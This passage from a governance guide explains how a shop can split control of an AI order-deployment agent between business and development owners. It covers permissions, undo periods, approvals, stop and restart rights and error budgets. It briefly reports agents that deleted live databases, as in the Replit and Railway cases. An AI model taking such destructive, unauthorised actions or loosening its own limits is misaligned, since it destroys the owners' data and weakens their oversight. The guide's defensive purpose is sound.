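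A cyber insurance policy written with intruders in mind may not clearly cover a deletion by the company's own agent using a valid key. The shop should describe this case to its insurer and ask for a written answer on whether it is covered. It should ask again at each renewal, because the insurer can add an exclusion then.

### Who does what for the order agent

For any control, someone has to set it, enforce it and test it, and someone may have authority to relax it. These jobs need not belong to the same person. The shop could divide them like this, with the head of orders as business owner and the head of the platform team as development owner:

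| Control | Who sets it | Who enforces it | Who may relax it | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permissions:** the agent may deploy order code but not delete data or change its own access | Business owner names the harmful operations, and development owner creates the credential | Hosting platform | Both owners together, for a fixed time | Development owner uses the agent's credential to try to delete an empty live database |
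| **Undo period:** seven days for deleted order data | Business owner | Hosting platform | Business owner | Development owner deletes and recovers a test database |
| **Action limits:** three releases a day, each starting with 10 percent of orders | Business owner sets the acceptable loss, and development owner turns it into limits | Release system | Business owner | Development owner releases a broken change in a test shop |
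| **Approval:** any change to prices, payments or order statuses | Business owner | Release system | Business owner | Security team submits a harmful change to see whether the approver refuses it |
| **Stop authority:** either owner | Both owners | A program outside the agent that disables its keys and freezes its releases | Nobody while the agent is running | Each owner in turn, during a release |
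| **Restore tests:** every three months | Business owner sets how much data and time the shop can afford to lose | Release system, which blocks the agent when a test is overdue | Business owner, once | Development owner restores a copy, and business owner compares it with payment records |

Either owner may tighten a control alone. If the hosting platform in the table doesn't offer the seven-day undo period, the shop needs a separate backup.

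Under this arrangement, the release system would have sent the "hold" change to the head of orders, because it affects an order status. She should see a sentence such as "staff will no longer be able to hold orders", since she may not be able to read the code. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and suggests tracking how often people reject requests and how quickly they answer. If she approves 200 changes in a row, each within five seconds, she has probably stopped reading them. If nobody answers, the system should refuse the change.

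Business and development owners are most likely to disagree about relaxing a limit. A week before a big sale, the platform team may want ten releases a day instead of three. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes linking an agent's freedom to an error budget, an agreed allowance of mistakes. The shop might allow two harmful releases a quarter. The agent can deploy routine changes alone while some of the budget remains. After that, every change needs approval until the next quarter.

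Such a budget lets the owners agree on the rule before either is under pressure. But the paper's three studies classify past failures, existing tools and companies' public deployments, so they do not show whether such budgets prevent harm. A budget also counts mistakes only after they happen. The owners could reasonably use one to set how many releases the agent makes without approval, but they should never use it to give the agent permission to delete the order database.

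### Setting a limit and enforcing it

The table assigns each control to a party that can enforce it whatever the agent does. The two database deletions support this approach. Lemkin could write an instruction to freeze changes, but only Replit's platform could have enforced it. Crane could not delay a deletion that went straight to Railway. Both platforms could have prevented the losses, and both later changed their defaults.

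But the party that enforces a limit should not necessarily choose it. Railway can hold a deleted volume for any number of days, but it doesn't know which customers close for the weekend. A payroll agent in IMDA's framework shows how a company can separate the two jobs. At the data company Terminal 3, the human resources director signs an authorisation before each monthly payroll. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the largest total transfer. Secure hardware then checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The director can therefore set limits that the agent cannot raise, without needing to understand the hardware. Terminal 3 builds this kind of technology, and the case study gives no figures on how well it works.

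The shop's platform team administers the release system, so it could raise the limit on releases without asking the head of orders. American brokers face a similar problem with customers who want larger trades, and their regulator requires the broker to keep exclusive control of the limits. The shop can set the release system to require the head of orders to approve any change to the limits. An administrator may still be able to remove that requirement, so the system should also automatically notify the head of orders of every change and keep a record that the platform team can't edit.

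Technical controls cannot enforce some judgements. A release system can detect that orders are failing, but not that a new delivery message misleads customers. For such changes, the shop has to rely on people reading a sample, and the business owner is better suited to this than the development owner.

### Either owner may stop the agent, but both must restart it

The last principle is that either owner should be able to stop the agent immediately, without asking the other, but the agent should restart only when both agree. This principle is a proposal and does not come from IMDA's framework or the NCSC's guidance.

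The argument for letting either owner stop the agent is that waiting for agreement can cost much more than a false alarm. Suppose the shop takes $1,000 of orders a minute, and the agent releases a faulty change to 10 percent of them. Those orders all fail, so the shop loses $100 a minute in sales. The head of orders sees the failures just before the release reaches all orders. If she must wait ten minutes for the platform team's consent, the shop loses $10,000 in that time, which is $9,000 more than if she had frozen the release at 10 percent.

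Suppose also that a false stop delays the platform team's work for three hours at $200 an hour, or $600. One justified stop then pays for 15 false ones. A false stop could cost much more if customers depend on the agent directly. If it also cost $9,000, at least half of the stops would have to be justified to break even.

Two owners are also more likely than one to notice a fault. If each independently has a 70 percent chance of noticing it within five minutes, the chance that at least one does is 91 percent, but the chance that both do is only 49 percent. A second owner adds very little if both watch the same dashboard and it is wrong, so the head of orders should watch the orders themselves while the platform team watches the software.

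The business owner's stop button should freeze the release where it is and disable the agent's keys. It should not always restore the previous version automatically, because that can make matters worse, as it did at Knight Capital. The platform team should decide whether to roll back.

Some preparation makes the stop more precise. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket recommends one key per agent, which staff can disable on the provider's own platform. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight notes that one cloud platform may trust credentials from another, so staff need to remove that trust too. If the stop is temporary, they should record these settings before changing them so they can restore the agent correctly.

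Both owners should approve a restart because they know different things. The development owner should confirm that the team has found the cause, fixed it and tested the fix. The business owner should confirm that the orders are correct and that any waiting work is still wanted. In the "hold" case, engineers could restore the missing status in a few minutes and reasonably believe that the agent was safe to restart. Only the head of orders would know that staff still had to recall 40 parcels and check the weekend's remaining orders. The release system should require approvals from two different people and must not accept the agent's own identity as either approver.

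### What shared authority costs

Letting either owner stop the agent leads to more false stops. If each owner makes one false stop a quarter, the shop has eight a year, which would cost $4,800 at $600 each. The shop could reduce false stops by telling each owner which signs justify a stop, but a strict list would bring back the hesitation the rule is meant to remove. Reviewing false stops without blaming anyone is probably better. If an owner stops the agent every week, the shop should review the agent's work as well as the owner's judgement.

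Restarts also become slower. If each owner answers within an hour 90 percent of the time, both do so only about 81 percent of the time. Giving each owner a deputy would raise that to about 98 percent, if one of each pair answered within an hour 99 percent of the time. The shop also needs a way to carry on without the agent, or the head of orders will feel pressure to approve a restart that she hasn't checked.

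Requiring two approvals can also weaken accountability. The development owner may assume that the business owner has checked the consequences, while the business owner assumes that the engineers would not propose an unsafe restart. At Citigroup, several groups might have acted on the alerts, but none stopped the sale. Having each owner sign a different statement reduces this risk because reviewers can later find out which statement was wrong, but both owners may still sign without checking.

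The rule also gives each owner a veto, so a head of orders who never wanted the agent could stop it on a weak pretext and refuse to restart it. A named senior manager should settle any disagreement that lasts longer than a day and record the reason for overruling an owner. That manager shouldn't be able to cancel a stop while the cause is unknown.

Requiring both owners to approve a restart after every minor halt would be excessive. If a circuit breaker trips because three routine releases failed in testing and no customer saw them, one designated person could restart the agent, as the European trading rules allow after a limit on repeated execution is reached. The shop could require both approvals only when a change has reached live orders or a person has pressed the stop. An engineer who is unsure which case applies should ask both owners.
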